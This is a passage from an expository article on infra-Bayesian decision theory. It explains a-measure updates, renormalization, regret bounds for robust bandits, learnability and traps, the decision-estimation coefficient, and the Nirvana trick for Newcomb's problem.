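The agent says "tails", as it planned, and the two minimums equal the lower expectations of the corresponding policies in the first table. More generally, the raw update preserves the agent's ranking of any two policies that do the same thing outside *L*. Each policy's expected reward is the sum of a part earned inside *L* and a part earned outside it, and the raw update only moves the outside part into the constant. The total stays the same under every a-measure, so the minimum does too.

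The last step is renormalization, which corresponds to a Bayesian rescaling probabilities to sum to one. Aryal and colleagues set two conditions: a reward of 0 everywhere must have a lower expectation of 0, and a reward of 1 everywhere must have a lower expectation of 1. In the example, before renormalization, a guaranteed reward of 0 on heads is worth 0.25, the smaller constant, and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 0.75. The agent therefore subtracts 0.25 from both constants, then divides the constants and scale factors by 0.5, the difference between the two values. COPY ends up with a scale factor of 1 and a constant of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS with a scale factor of 1 and a constant of 0. Saying "tails" is now worth 0.5 and saying "heads" is worth 0. Renormalization never changes the ranking of the options, because it subtracts the same amount from each option's value and divides by the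 same positive number.

Renormalization fails if the difference is zero. In that case nothing the agent earns after the observation can raise its guaranteed value, so all its options are equally good. A Bayesian has the same problem after observing something it gave a probability of zero.

### Infradistributions

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets several conditions. It must be non-empty, closed and convex, and it must satisfy the two conditions of renormalization. A further condition makes sure that there is only one infradistribution for each pattern of guaranteed values. If someone takes an a-measure in the set and adds a copy with a larger constant, the copy has a higher value for every reward function, so it never supplies the minimum. Two sets that differ only in such additions lead to the same decisions. Appel and Kosoy remove the difference by putting in every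 point that can never lower a minimum. (For mathematical convenience, they include some points whose measure is partly negative, provided that the constant is large enough to outweigh the negative part.)

A point is minimal if it cannot be made by adding something to another point in the set. The minimal points determine every guaranteed value, and if two infradistributions have different minimal points, some reward function has a different guaranteed value in each. The remaining conditions are that the minimal points have no negative part and, in the simpler version of the theory, that their scale factors are below some fixed limit.

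Minimal points also make the theory easier to compute with. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that stores only the corners of the set of minimal points, just as one can describe a polygon by its vertices. The raw update is linear, so it creates no new corners, and the agent only has to update the stored ones.

The same belief can also take the form of a list that gives every possible reward function its guaranteed value. Appel and Kosoy prove that the list and the set carry the same information, a relation that mathematicians call Legendre–Fenchel duality. With rewards between 0 and 1, a list comes from an infradistribution if it has the following properties:

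- Raising some rewards never lowers the guaranteed value.
- The average of two reward functions is worth at least as much as the average of their two values.
- A reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0, and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1.
- Small changes in the rewards make only small changes in the value.

An ordinary probability distribution also has these properties, but under it the average of two reward functions is worth exactly the average of their values. Kosoy told AXRP that she finds this description more elegant than the one with sets. She sees a probability distribution as a way to calculate expected values, and infra-Bayesianism as allowing more cautious ways, under which a mixture of reward functions can be worth more than the average of their values.

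A credal set is the simplest kind of infradistribution, but an update can turn it into one that no credal set can represent. After the coin lands heads, saying "tails" is worth 0.5, the smaller of 0 + 0.5 in COPY and 1 + 0 in REVERSE HEADS. If the rewards on heads were half as large, it would still be worth 0.5, because the sums would be 0 + 0.5 and 0.5 + 0. Under any credal set, halving the rewards halves the lower expectation, so the constants (the second term in each sum) add something to the theory that credal sets lack.

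### How Bayes' rule comes back

Suppose the agent starts with a single probability distribution, which gives the event *L* probability *p*, and the excluded branches contribute *c* to its expected reward. The raw update leaves a scale factor of *p* and a constant of *c*, so a reward of 0 on *L* is worth *c* and a reward of 1 is worth *p* + *c*. Renormalization subtracts *c* and divides by *p*. This leaves a constant of 0 and the original distribution conditioned on *L*, which is the result Bayes' rule gives. The value of the excluded branches cancels out, so a Bayesian can ignore it.

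An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over several hypotheses updates each one separately and then reweights them. A Bayesian would multiply each weight by the probability the hypothesis gave the evidence. The infra-Bayesian multiplies it by the number that renormalization divides by, which is how much the guaranteed value rises when the agent earns 1 on *L* instead of 0. For a hypothesis with a single distribution, this is the probability of *L*. For other hypotheses, it measures how much the agent's result on *L* affects the guaranteed value. If this number is zero, the hypothesis drops out, and the agent keeps planning for the hypotheses under which its choices still matter.

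Aryal and colleagues checked the special case in code. They gave a Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent the same hypotheses about two slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out, and represented all of the infra-Bayesian agent's uncertainty with one a-measure. With the same random seeds, the two agents had the same regret and the same probability of choosing each arm in all four environments. This confirms that the program follows Bayes' rule where it should, but it doesn't test the constants, because they cancel out when there is only one a-measure.

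### Beliefs that depend on rewards

With more than one a-measure, the excluded branches do not cancel out, and the updated belief depends on what the agent planned to do there. If the agent in the coin example had mistakenly planned to say "heads" on tails, the constants after the coin lands heads would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" would then have a minimum value of 0.25 and saying "tails" a minimum of 0, so the agent should now say "heads". The environments and evidence are unchanged, so the best response differs only because of what the agent planned to do if the coin landed tails.

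The rewards on the excluded branches also matter. Suppose that once the light is on, stopping the machine earns the engineer 0.8 under P and 0.1 under Q, while running it earns 0.2 under P and 0.9 under Q. The choice depends on what the engineer would have earned if the light had stayed off.

| Reward if the light had stayed off | Stop: P | Stop: Q | Run: P | Run: Q | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
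| 0 | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.009 | run |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.991 | 0.600 | 0.999 | stop |

If the engineer earns nothing when the light stays off, Q pays nothing 99 percent of the time. The engineer can improve the guarantee only by doing well in the remaining 1 percent, and so acts as if Q were true, even though the light was fifty times more likely under P. If the engineer would have earned 1 with the light off, Q already pays well 99 percent of the time, so the engineer guards against P instead. The choice switches when the reward for the light staying off is about 0.2.

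*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an outsider's attempt to explain the theory, applies the same two extremes to a search for a phone in a dark room. With a reward of 1 on the excluded branches, it finds that the distribution that predicted the evidence badly gains mass, and it warns that a little noise could make the agent start its search again. This confuses the two parts of an a-measure, the scale factor and the constant. In the engineer's case, a reward of 1 gives Q, the model that predicted badly, a scale factor of 0.02 and a constant of 0.98, while P has 1 and 0. The large constant makes Q less likely to be the worst case, so the evidence counts in the expected direction. The warning fits a reward of 0 better, because the scale factors are then 50 for P and 1 for Q, both constants are 0, and Q usually determines the choice.

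An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices and sticks to them must let its updated beliefs depend to some extent on rewards. This may seem wrong, since two agents with the same initial beliefs and the same evidence should presumably agree about the world even if they want different things. In Ellsberg's problem, with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow, the maximin agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, and a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Suppose the agent learns that the marble it drew is not yellow. Both choices are now between red and blue, and they differ only in the reward that yellow would have paid (0 in the first pair of bets and 1 in the second). An agent that ignores this reward must choose the same colour both times, and so must break one of its two plans. Setwise conditioning gives red a lower expectation of 1/3 and blue 0, so the agent abandons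 its plan to bet on "blue or yellow". The infra-Bayesian update leads the agent to choose red in the first case and blue in the second, as planned.

A reader of Appel and Kosoy's introduction suggested that the earlier plan has no authority, because the later self may be right and the earlier self wrong. The reader used the version of the coin example in which REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1. After the coin lands heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing. Kosoy replied that a Bayesian's prior is also subjective, and that a Bayesian could similarly ask why later beliefs should follow from it by Bayes' rule. She thinks it is still worth asking how an agent would behave if its earlier self could enforce its preferences. Learning guarantees are also stated relative to the prior, so an algorithm meant to satisfy them should stay consistent with it. She conceded that an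 earlier self may sometimes have good reason to trust the later self's judgement over its own, for example when the later self has had more time to compute.

The reply is convincing for an agent that wants to carry out a plan, but it does not make the updated infradistribution a description of the world. A credal set can be read as the claim that the true distribution is in the set, which is either true or false. Adding the constants makes the claim harder to state. Kosoy suggested treating a general infradistribution as a fuzzy property, under which the agent is guaranteed more for some distributions than for others. That describes a guarantee and leaves open what the agent thinks is likely. The agent's initial beliefs do not have this problem, since they are independent of its rewards, and it can keep them with a record of its observations. If its goals change, it has to go back to those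 initial beliefs, because the constants in its updated beliefs were calculated for the old goals.

The update rule also has a practical drawback, because the agent has to know what it would have earned on branches that never happened. As adamShimi points out, the rule does not make this any easier to calculate. An agent that updates because it cannot plan for every history in advance still needs at least an estimate of how the other histories would have gone.

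### What economists do instead

Economists had been working on the same conflict since the early 1990s. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who published axioms for maximin in 1989, published a family of update rules in 1993. Their agent compares two options after an event by imagining that it would have received some fixed outcome if the event had not happened, and asking which option it would have preferred in advance. Kosoy has acknowledged that this is equivalent to the infra-Bayesian update, although Gilboa and Schmeidler treated beliefs as rankings of actions rather than using a-measures.

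In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider kept setwise conditioning but restricted the sets to rectangular ones. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of its forecasts for the next observation with its forecasts for what follows each possible observation, which lets Murphy choose separately at every branch. The worst case for a whole plan then combines the worst cases for its branches, so an agent that conditions each distribution separately never abandons its plan. Standard robust Markov decision processes rely on the same property.

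To make its set rectangular, the agent may have to add distributions that it has no reason to consider possible. In the coin example, the set must include a world that works like COPY on heads and like REVERSE HEADS on tails. Always saying "tails" then has a lower expectation of 0.25, the same as naming the face that came up. The agent is consistent because it was already indifferent between these two policies at the start, but it has lost the 0.50 that it could have guaranteed.

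The loss is worse in Ellsberg's problem if the agent expects to learn whether the marble is yellow. In the original set, the probability of yellow can be as low as 0, and the probability of red after "not yellow" can be as high as 1. A rectangular set has to allow both at once, which means allowing a bag with only red marbles, even though the agent knows that 60 of the 90 are blue or yellow. The lower expectation of the bet on "blue or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 0, and the agent no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. Rectangular sets are therefore reasonable when the unknown factors at different times are unrelated, but they discard useful knowledge when one unknown fact links the branches.

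In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff looked for update rules that work with any credal set and keep the agent to its plan. Under their rules, the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in the set, depending on its preferences, the event, the options it had and its plan. For example, an agent that has bet on "blue or yellow" and learns that the marble is not yellow could condition only the distributions that give blue an initial probability of at least 1/6. Blue and red then have the same lower expectation, 1/3, so the agent has no reason to regret its bet.

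Hanany and Klibanoff's update keeps beliefs as an ordinary set of distributions, without scale factors or constants, but the agent has to discard some distributions that the evidence does not rule out. It also guarantees less consistency. It ensures that the chosen plan stays optimal, whereas the infra-Bayesian update preserves the ranking of all ways of continuing, given what the agent would have done had the evidence been different. Both updates depend on the agent's plan. Epstein and Schneider avoid this dependence by restricting which beliefs the agent can start with.

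### How much the update rule matters

Appel and Kosoy developed a-measures because they could not find a good update rule for plain sets of distributions or environments. Kosoy later became less sure that the theory needed such a rule. When someone described infra-Bayesianism as imprecise probability with a better update rule, she replied that the rule is nice to have but good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. She also said it was unclear how general the agent's beliefs need to be. Her first results on learning used a class of infradistributions even narrower than credal sets, while other applications seemed to work better with broader classes.

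A designer might also be able to use a much cruder rule. Kosoy suspects that if the agent can always get from any state of the environment to any other, it could forget everything except the current state and lose only a little expected reward. She has not published a proof. The claim is plausible because in such an environment no single branch has much effect on the reward the agent can get in the long run, so the constants matter less. They matter most in short problems with high stakes, like the bet on the coin, where the agent has no later rounds to make up for a bad choice.

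## Can an agent that plans for the worst case learn?

An agent that considers several causal laws possible has to act to find out which it can rely on. Murphy controls whatever the true law leaves open and can use this to mislead the agent, for example by making a bad option look good for a while. Still, under fairly broad conditions, the agent eventually does about as well as if it had known the true law from the start.

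### Regret against a law

An agent with a prior over laws averages across them but takes the minimum within each one. In the earlier example of guessing 100 bits, an agent that knew which law held could guarantee 50 correct guesses. The plan worth 49.6 guarantees 50 if the even-numbered bits are always 0 and 49 if they are always 1, so its regret is 0 under the first law and 1 under the second. Its average regret under the prior is 0.4.

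In general, let *E*(π, Λ) be the lower expectation of the agent's total reward over the credal set that the law Λ assigns to the policy π. Then

regret of π against Λ = max over π′ of *E*(π′, Λ) − *E*(π, Λ).

Each term has its own worst case, so the formula compares two guarantees, not how two policies would do in the same world.

A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies, one for each task length, makes the regret per step approach zero against every law in the class as the task gets longer. (The formal definition uses a discount rate that approaches one.) The two laws about bits form a learnable class because a wrong first guess loses one point, no matter how many bits follow.

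If an agent's regret is small when averaged over its prior, it cannot be large against any law with substantial prior weight. For example, if the average is 0.01 per step, the regret against a law with weight 0.1 is at most 0.1, because regret is never negative. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that an agent that maximizes its prior-weighted guarantee will therefore learn any learnable countable class, provided its prior gives every law some weight.

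More than one law can be true at once. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an agent with low regret against all its laws earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees. Suppose all 100 bits are 0 and the agent also has a law under which every bit is 0. Low regret then requires nearly 100 correct guesses, whereas the first law alone would require about 50. An agent that plans for the worst case can therefore still exploit a harmless world, as long as one of its laws describes the regularity it needs.

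### Why put an ordinary prior on laws?

Some readers have found this arrangement strange because the agent assigns probabilities to laws, assumes the worst within each law, and then uses ordinary probability again within each distribution. It is also unclear what the probability of a law could mean if the agent cannot assign probabilities to what the law leaves open.

Kosoy replied that average regret and worst-case regret are both standard in ordinary reinforcement learning, and that both apply directly to infra-Bayesianism. Her papers mostly prove bounds that hold for every law in a class, and these bounds need no prior. When there is a prior, average regret measures how well the agent learns. She also said that a designer could build such a prior from one that favours simple hypotheses. Most of those hypotheses are too hard to compute with, so the designer would replace each one with a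 manageable law that partly describes it, and give that law the same weight.

She added that a prior can also be seen as a way of making the agent care less about its regret against complex laws, which take longer to learn. This is her most convincing reply, because it still works if several laws can be true at once. In that case the prior's weights cannot be probabilities of rival possibilities, but they can still express how much each law's regret should count.

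An agent could instead take the minimum over laws as well, but a single hopeless law would then give every plan the same value. Suppose the bit-guessing agent adds a law that leaves every bit open. Any plan might get every guess wrong under this law, so the minimum over all the laws is 0 for every plan, and the agent has no reason to learn. With a prior, the hopeless law adds 0 to the value of every plan, so it doesn't change their ranking. Minimizing the largest regret also avoids the problem, because no plan has regret against the hopeless law. Kosoy allows for a credal set of priors over laws, which includes average regret and worst-case regret as special cases.

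### Traps

There are classes of laws that no agent can learn. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The class contains two laws, and a different door is the good one under each. If the agent goes left, its regret per step is 0 against one law and 1 against the other, however long the task lasts. Tossing a coin gives a regret per step of 0.5 against both.

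A trap is a mistake that the agent can never undo. Traps are also a problem for an ordinary Bayesian, and infra-Bayesianism does not try to solve the problem. A prior still determines a best door in the example, but the agent is not guaranteed to do nearly as well as one that knew the truth. This is a serious limit on both theories, because the real world has many traps, including death.

Learning is possible if the agent can always recover. Kosoy proved that a class of laws is learnable if each law has finitely many states and the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, whatever Murphy does within the law. The result holds even if the states are hidden.

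The reason that Murphy's tricks fail is easiest to see when the rounds are separate and nothing carries over. Suppose the true law guarantees an average of 0.5 from the left lever and 0.3 from the right. The bird usually steps on the lever with the better average so far, and tries the other one now and then, less and less often. Murphy could let the right lever pay 0.9 for 100 rounds to attract the bird, then cut it to 0.3. The right lever's average would take another 200 rounds to fall to 0.5, at which point the bird would leave. By then it would have earned 150 over 300 rounds, exactly what the left lever guarantees. To attract the bird, Murphy has to pay in advance for everything it takes back. (This depends on the stakes staying the same from round to round, which a speaker who builds up trust before telling one large lie can avoid.)

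A similar method works for longer tasks that come in separate episodes. If the agent has finitely many laws, it can work out the best policy for each one and treat these policies as the levers. An existing algorithm, Exp3, then chooses among them at random and gradually favours those that have brought high rewards. It does almost as well as the best of these policies, which gets at least the reward that the true law guarantees.

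### When no law describes the whole pattern

Low regret against every law in a class does not ensure sensible behaviour in every environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square larger than 1. This version uses invented rewards. A bit appears on each turn, and the agent can press a button that does nothing. The agent earns 3 if the bit is 0, plus 1 whenever it doesn't press the button, so it should never press.

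Suppose the bit is 1 on square-free turns and 0 on all others. Consider a policy that normally leaves the button alone, but presses it for as long as the bits match this pattern. A classical learner could have this flaw and still have low regret if its hypotheses are all processes with finitely many states that the learner can move between. Under each of these hypotheses, the pattern is vanishingly unlikely to continue, so the flaw adds almost nothing to the learner's regret.

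An infra-Bayesian agent could have a law under which the bit is 0 on every turn divisible by 4 or 9 and can be 0 or 1 on the rest. Those turns make up a third of the total, so an agent that never presses is guaranteed 2 per turn. But if the agent has the flaw, Murphy can produce the square-free pattern, which the law allows. About 39 percent of the bits are then 0, and the agent presses every time, so it earns only about 1.18 per turn, a regret of about 0.82. An agent with low regret against this law therefore cannot have the flaw, even though the law describes only part of the pattern.

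A cruder class of laws would not be enough. Suppose the agent's laws only limit the probability of a 1 on each turn. Under a law that leaves the bits completely open, Murphy can hold the agent to 1 per turn by making every bit 1. Exploiting the flaw with the square-free pattern would leave the agent with 1.18, so the flaw does not lower its guarantee. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore need laws that come close enough to the truth, and nobody has shown how rich a class has to be for the environments a real agent would meet. The same post describes the general guarantees proved so far as weak, though better than the classical ones.

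### A zero-sum game on every round

Learnability requires regret per step to vanish eventually but does not say how quickly. Kosoy's master's thesis studies the speed for bandits, tasks made up of separate rounds in which the agent picks one of several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. In the version that Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced and later papers call robust bandits, each round has the following steps:

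1. The agent picks an arm *x*.
2. The adversary, who sees the arm, picks a distribution from the credal set *H*(*x*).
3. Chance draws an outcome *y* from that distribution.
4. The agent sees *y* and gets the reward *r*(*x*, *y*).

The agent knows the reward function and the class of possible laws, but not which law *H* is true. The adversary, Murphy, can respond to everything that has happened so far. Each round is a zero-sum game because Murphy gains what the agent loses. The game's value is the highest lower expectation of any arm. The regret over *N* rounds is *N* times this value, minus the lowest expected total reward that an adversary obeying *H* can force on the agent.

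One of Kosoy's examples is a city setting its traffic lights. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. An arm is a setting of the lights, an outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward falls as drivers spend longer at red lights. A law fixes two averages, the number of trips on the crossing road and the combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema. It leaves open how residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and the lights. If the wait is longer on the beach road, Murphy can send everyone to the beach, so a setting with a good guarantee keeps the two waits about equal.

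In ordinary adversarial bandits, regret is instead the gap between the agent's total reward and what the best single arm would have earned against the same choices by the adversary. Suppose a law guarantees the bird 0.5 from the left lever and 0.3 from the right, but in fact the left lever pays 0.5 and the right pays 0.8 in every round. A bird that always steps left has no regret against this law, but it earns 0.3 less per round than the best arm would have.

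With few arms, the agent can meet the stricter standard. Exp3 keeps its regret in hindsight roughly proportional to the square root of the number of arms times the number of rounds. The best arm in hindsight earns at least the value of the game on average, so Exp3 also has low regret against the true law, even though it uses no information about laws. With very many arms, the hindsight standard is achievable only if similar arms earn similar rewards. That may be false for the traffic lights, because drivers may suddenly switch roads when a wait passes some threshold. Kosoy assumes only that the credal set changes in a regular way from arm to arm, and Murphy can behave as erratically as the set allows. The hindsight standard is even less suitable for tasks with several steps. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of such tasks where regret in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the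 task.

Kosoy's main upper bound is proportional to √*N*, apart from logarithmic factors. It applies to laws that restrict only the average outcome, using linear equations, as in the traffic example. The coefficient grows with the square of *Z*, the dimension of the class of laws (roughly, the number of unknown quantities that distinguish one law from another). It also depends on a number *S* between 0 and 1, which measures how cleanly the equations cut through the space of outcomes. Suppose the possible average outcomes form a disc, and a law allows only those on a line across it. If the line passes through the centre, *S* is large. If it barely touches the edge, *S* is close to 0, and a small error in estimating the line can greatly change which averages seem possible.

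No algorithm can improve on √*N* in general. Ordinary linear bandits, in which an arm's expected reward is a linear function of its features, are a special case of Kosoy's setting. Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved in 2008 that worst-case regret on linear bandits is at least a constant times *D*√*N*, where *D* is the number of features. Kosoy's lower bounds show that some dependence on *S* is also unavoidable. But if there is a clear, precisely defined gap between the best arms and the rest, her algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

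The restriction to equations excludes some laws that one might naturally want to use, such as "this arm pays at least 0.3 on average", which is an inequality. If the agent observes only its reward, a linear equation can either fix an arm's average or leave it unconstrained. Kosoy found that simple classes of laws built from inequalities on the average reward often have poor regret bounds. With many arms, an agent that plans for the worst case may therefore need to observe something besides its reward, such as the number of trips on each road.

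### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy ask more generally what makes a class of laws hard to learn. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary hypotheses. An agent should choose actions that either earn nearly the best possible reward or help it find out which hypothesis is true, and the coefficient measures how much it must lose when it can do neither. In one version, it is

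min over *p* of max over *M* of [*V*(*M*) − average of *f*(*M*, *a*)],

where *p* is a distribution over actions *a*, *f*(*M*, *a*) is the expected reward of *a* under the hypothesis *M*, and *V*(*M*) is the expected reward of the best action under *M*. The averages are over actions drawn from *p*. The maximum covers only hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from the agent's current estimate, meaning that the average squared distance between their predictions is at most ε², for some tolerance ε. The Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how different two distributions are.

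Suppose the bird estimates that both levers pay out half the time, and consider a rival hypothesis that differs only in that the right lever pays out with probability 0.9. If the bird always steps left, it never gets evidence against the rival, and it loses 0.4 per round if the rival is true. If it steps right with probability *q*, the average squared distance between the two hypotheses' predictions is about 0.106*q*. With ε² = 0.01, this distance exceeds ε² once *q* is above about 0.095. The rival then no longer counts, because the bird will soon find out whether it is true.

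For laws, Appel and Kosoy first change the measure of distance. If Ψ is the credal set in the agent's estimate and Φ is the one in a law, the distance from Ψ to Φ is

max over *P* in Ψ of min over *Q* in Φ of *D*(*P*, *Q*),

where *D* is the Hellinger distance. This is zero whenever the law allows everything in the estimate. For example, the estimate that the right lever pays half of the time is at distance zero from a law that allows any probability between 0.3 and 0.9. No amount of data that fits the estimate would rule this law out. The bird does not need to rule it out, however, because the law guarantees no more than the bird already expects to earn.

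They also replace *f*(*M*, *a*) with the reward that the agent's estimate predicts, since the environment may give more reward than the law's worst case. Finally, they soften the cut-off for which laws count. A law at twice the permitted squared distance can still count at half weight, so the coefficient limits the agent's regret even against laws that are fairly easy to distinguish from its estimate.

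On each round, the matching algorithm makes an estimate and draws an action from the distribution *p* that achieves the minimum. Its regret depends on the coefficient and on the quality of the estimates. The estimates have to stay close to the true law and must not keep predicting more reward than the agent gets. For ordinary hypotheses, accurate estimates don't overpredict in this way. Against an adversary that changes its behaviour, an agent that averages past outcomes may overestimate its reward by a fixed amount per round, however long it learns. Appel and Kosoy instead designed an estimator that imitates a prediction market.

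The resulting upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which classes of laws allow regret to grow as *T* raised to a power less than one, where *T* is the number of rounds. For linear laws, Appel and Kosoy keep the √*T* growth and reduce the dependence on the dimension from *Z*² to *Z*.

Their framework also covers robust Markov decision processes that the agent repeats in episodes. An action is then a policy for one episode, and an outcome is everything the agent observes during it. With *S* states (a different *S* from the one above), *A* actions, episodes of *H* steps and *T* episodes, the regret is at most about *H*√(*S*³*AT*), apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier bound for the same problem was about *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once *T* exceeds *S*⁷*A*/*H*⁶. With 10 states, 4 actions and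 episodes of 10 steps, that threshold is 40 episodes, but with 100 states it is 400 million.

### Learning which outcomes are possible

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem, with no rewards or probabilities. For example, a learner might want to predict a car's motion from the laws of physics without assuming anything about the driver. A car at rest may stay still or accelerate, but only up to some limit. A hypothesis therefore assigns to each situation *x* a set of possible results *h*(*x*).

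The learner also predicts a set, α, and then sees the actual result *y*. Its prediction is correct if *y* is in α and everything in α is in *h*(*x*), where *h* is the true hypothesis. The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if *y* is not in α, and an underconfidence mistake if α includes something outside *h*(*x*). It notices the first kind at once but may never notice the second, because it sees only one result, not the whole set *h*(*x*).

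Learning can be slow as a result. Suppose one of 1,000 yes-no questions always has the answer "yes", while the others can have either answer at any time. The learner doesn't know which question is the special one. If it predicts "yes or no" for that question, it makes an underconfidence mistake every time the question comes up, and it can't tell this from the answers. It can avoid repeating such mistakes by predicting "yes" for every question until it sees a "no", but each wrong prediction then eliminates only one hypothesis about which question is special, so the adversary can force 999 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis predicts a single answer, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses that include the true one needs to make at most 9 mistakes.

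Kosoy proves that classes of hypotheses fall into three groups, according to whether the smallest number of mistakes the learner can guarantee over *N* rounds stays below a constant, grows roughly as √*N*, or grows in proportion to *N*. In the first group, this number is exactly the "ambiguous Littlestone dimension", which she calculates from trees of the situations and results that an adversary could present. Ordinary online learning has only the first and last groups. All three also occur in apple tasting, a problem where the learner gets feedback only when it makes one of its two predictions, just as a person learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Kosoy shows how to translate any apple-tasting problem into one of hers without changing the smallest number of mistakes the learner can guarantee.

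### What an agent can learn in a reasonable time

These bounds limit an agent's lost reward or number of mistakes, but not the time it takes to compute its choices. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first robust-bandit algorithm for infinitely many arms that is efficient in both regret and computation. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of rounds *T* and the size of the problem, and its regret grows as √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. To count an algorithm as efficient, they require its regret to grow as a power of *T* with an exponent below one. Otherwise, a slow algorithm could qualify by delaying its calculations until enough rounds had passed.

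The algorithm works when the arms and the possible average outcomes each form a ball (a disc, in two dimensions), the reward is linear, and the laws are linear equations with *S* bounded away from 0. The learner maintains an ellipsoid that records which average outcomes Murphy has produced with which arms. It then picks the arm with the best worst case, counting only outcomes within the ellipsoid. This worst case is usually milder than the true one, since Murphy may not yet have shown everything the law allows. The learner is therefore optimistic about the law, but still plans for the worst outcome within it. If the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned about as much as it expected. It enlarges the ellipsoid only when the average outcome lies outside, so it never has to learn about outcomes that Murphy could produce but doesn't. The number of enlargements needed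 is proportional to the logarithm of *T*.

In a simpler version, the learner plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking the ellipsoid, and its regret grows as *T*^(2/3). The faster version checks after every round and moves on as soon as the outcomes fit badly enough. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this cuts the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from their notes and the weaker result.

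Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which means an efficient algorithm for it would also give efficient algorithms for many famous problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

| Arms | Average outcomes | Equations | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | linear | yes |
| simplex | ball | linear | yes, using Exp3 |
| general polytope | ball | linear | no, NP-hard |
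| ball | simplex | linear | no, NP-hard |
| ball | ball | trilinear | no, NP-hard |

A simplex generalizes a triangle to any number of dimensions. If the arms form a simplex, the learner only needs to consider its corners, so Exp3 works. A general polytope can have far too many corners for this approach. Trilinear equations contain products of the arm, the outcome and an unknown parameter of the law.

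The hard case where the outcomes form a simplex is common, because the probabilities of any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. This case also falls within the setting of Kosoy's thesis, so her √*N* bound does not come with an efficient algorithm in general. In all the hard cases in the table, planning is the difficulty, since even an agent that knew the true law could not efficiently find the arm with the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class where planning is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planning method would not be enough.

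Less is known about tasks with several steps. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for repeated episodes is not efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could also achieve regret proportional to √*T*. They mention an existing polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games whose regret grows at this rate, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's action at every step. An agent facing Murphy sees only what happens, and usually cannot tell which option Murphy chose from those the law allows.

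## What if the environment predicts the agent's choices?

The adversary in a robust bandit responds after seeing which arm the agent has picked. An opponent who can predict the agent may respond before the agent acts, or respond to what the agent would have done in a situation that never comes up. An ordinary environment can't represent this, because the probability of each next observation depends only on what the agent has actually done and seen.

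### Newcomb's problem

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Newcomb's Problem* describe the best-known example. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor fills the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves it empty if it expects two-boxing. The predictor in the notes is right 99 percent of the time, but this section uses one that is always right, called Omega, to simplify the arithmetic.

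Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. It recommends two-boxing because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the contents and recommends one-boxing, because one-boxers find the million.

Maximin over ordinary environments also leads to two-boxing. Suppose the agent considers two environments, one where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty. One-boxing earns $1,000,000 or nothing, and two-boxing earns $1,001,000 or $1,000. The lower expectations are $0 and $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. It mistakenly allows for outcomes that Omega's accuracy rules out, such as one-boxing and finding nothing.

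### The Nirvana trick

Appel and Kosoy noticed that Murphy already responds to the agent's whole policy, since Murphy picks the worst environment after the agent has chosen. A model can therefore use Murphy's choice to represent Omega's prediction, as long as Murphy has a reason to make the prediction correct. The construction has three steps:

1. For each policy the agent could follow, make a copy of the environment in which Omega has predicted that policy. The prediction is a fixed part of the copy, so each copy responds only to actions.
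2. Add a rule to every copy that if the agent ever acts against the prediction, it enters "Nirvana", a state with an enormous reward.
3. Put all the copies into one set, without probabilities, and choose the policy with the highest lower expectation.

| Policy | Copy that predicts one-boxing | Copy that predicts two-boxing | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
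| two-box | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy minimizes the agent's payoff, so it always picks the copy with the correct prediction. The agent therefore one-boxes. It never reaches Nirvana and doesn't need to believe it exists.

The trick depends on the agent judging each policy by its minimum over the copies. An agent that averaged over them would favour whichever policy made Nirvana most likely. When a reader raised this problem, the reply was that an agent that assumed the best case would need the opposite rule, with a wrong prediction sending it to hell. Murphy must also be able to avoid Nirvana whatever the agent does, or the agent would ignore everything else to pursue a reward it never receives.

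### Predictions about other branches

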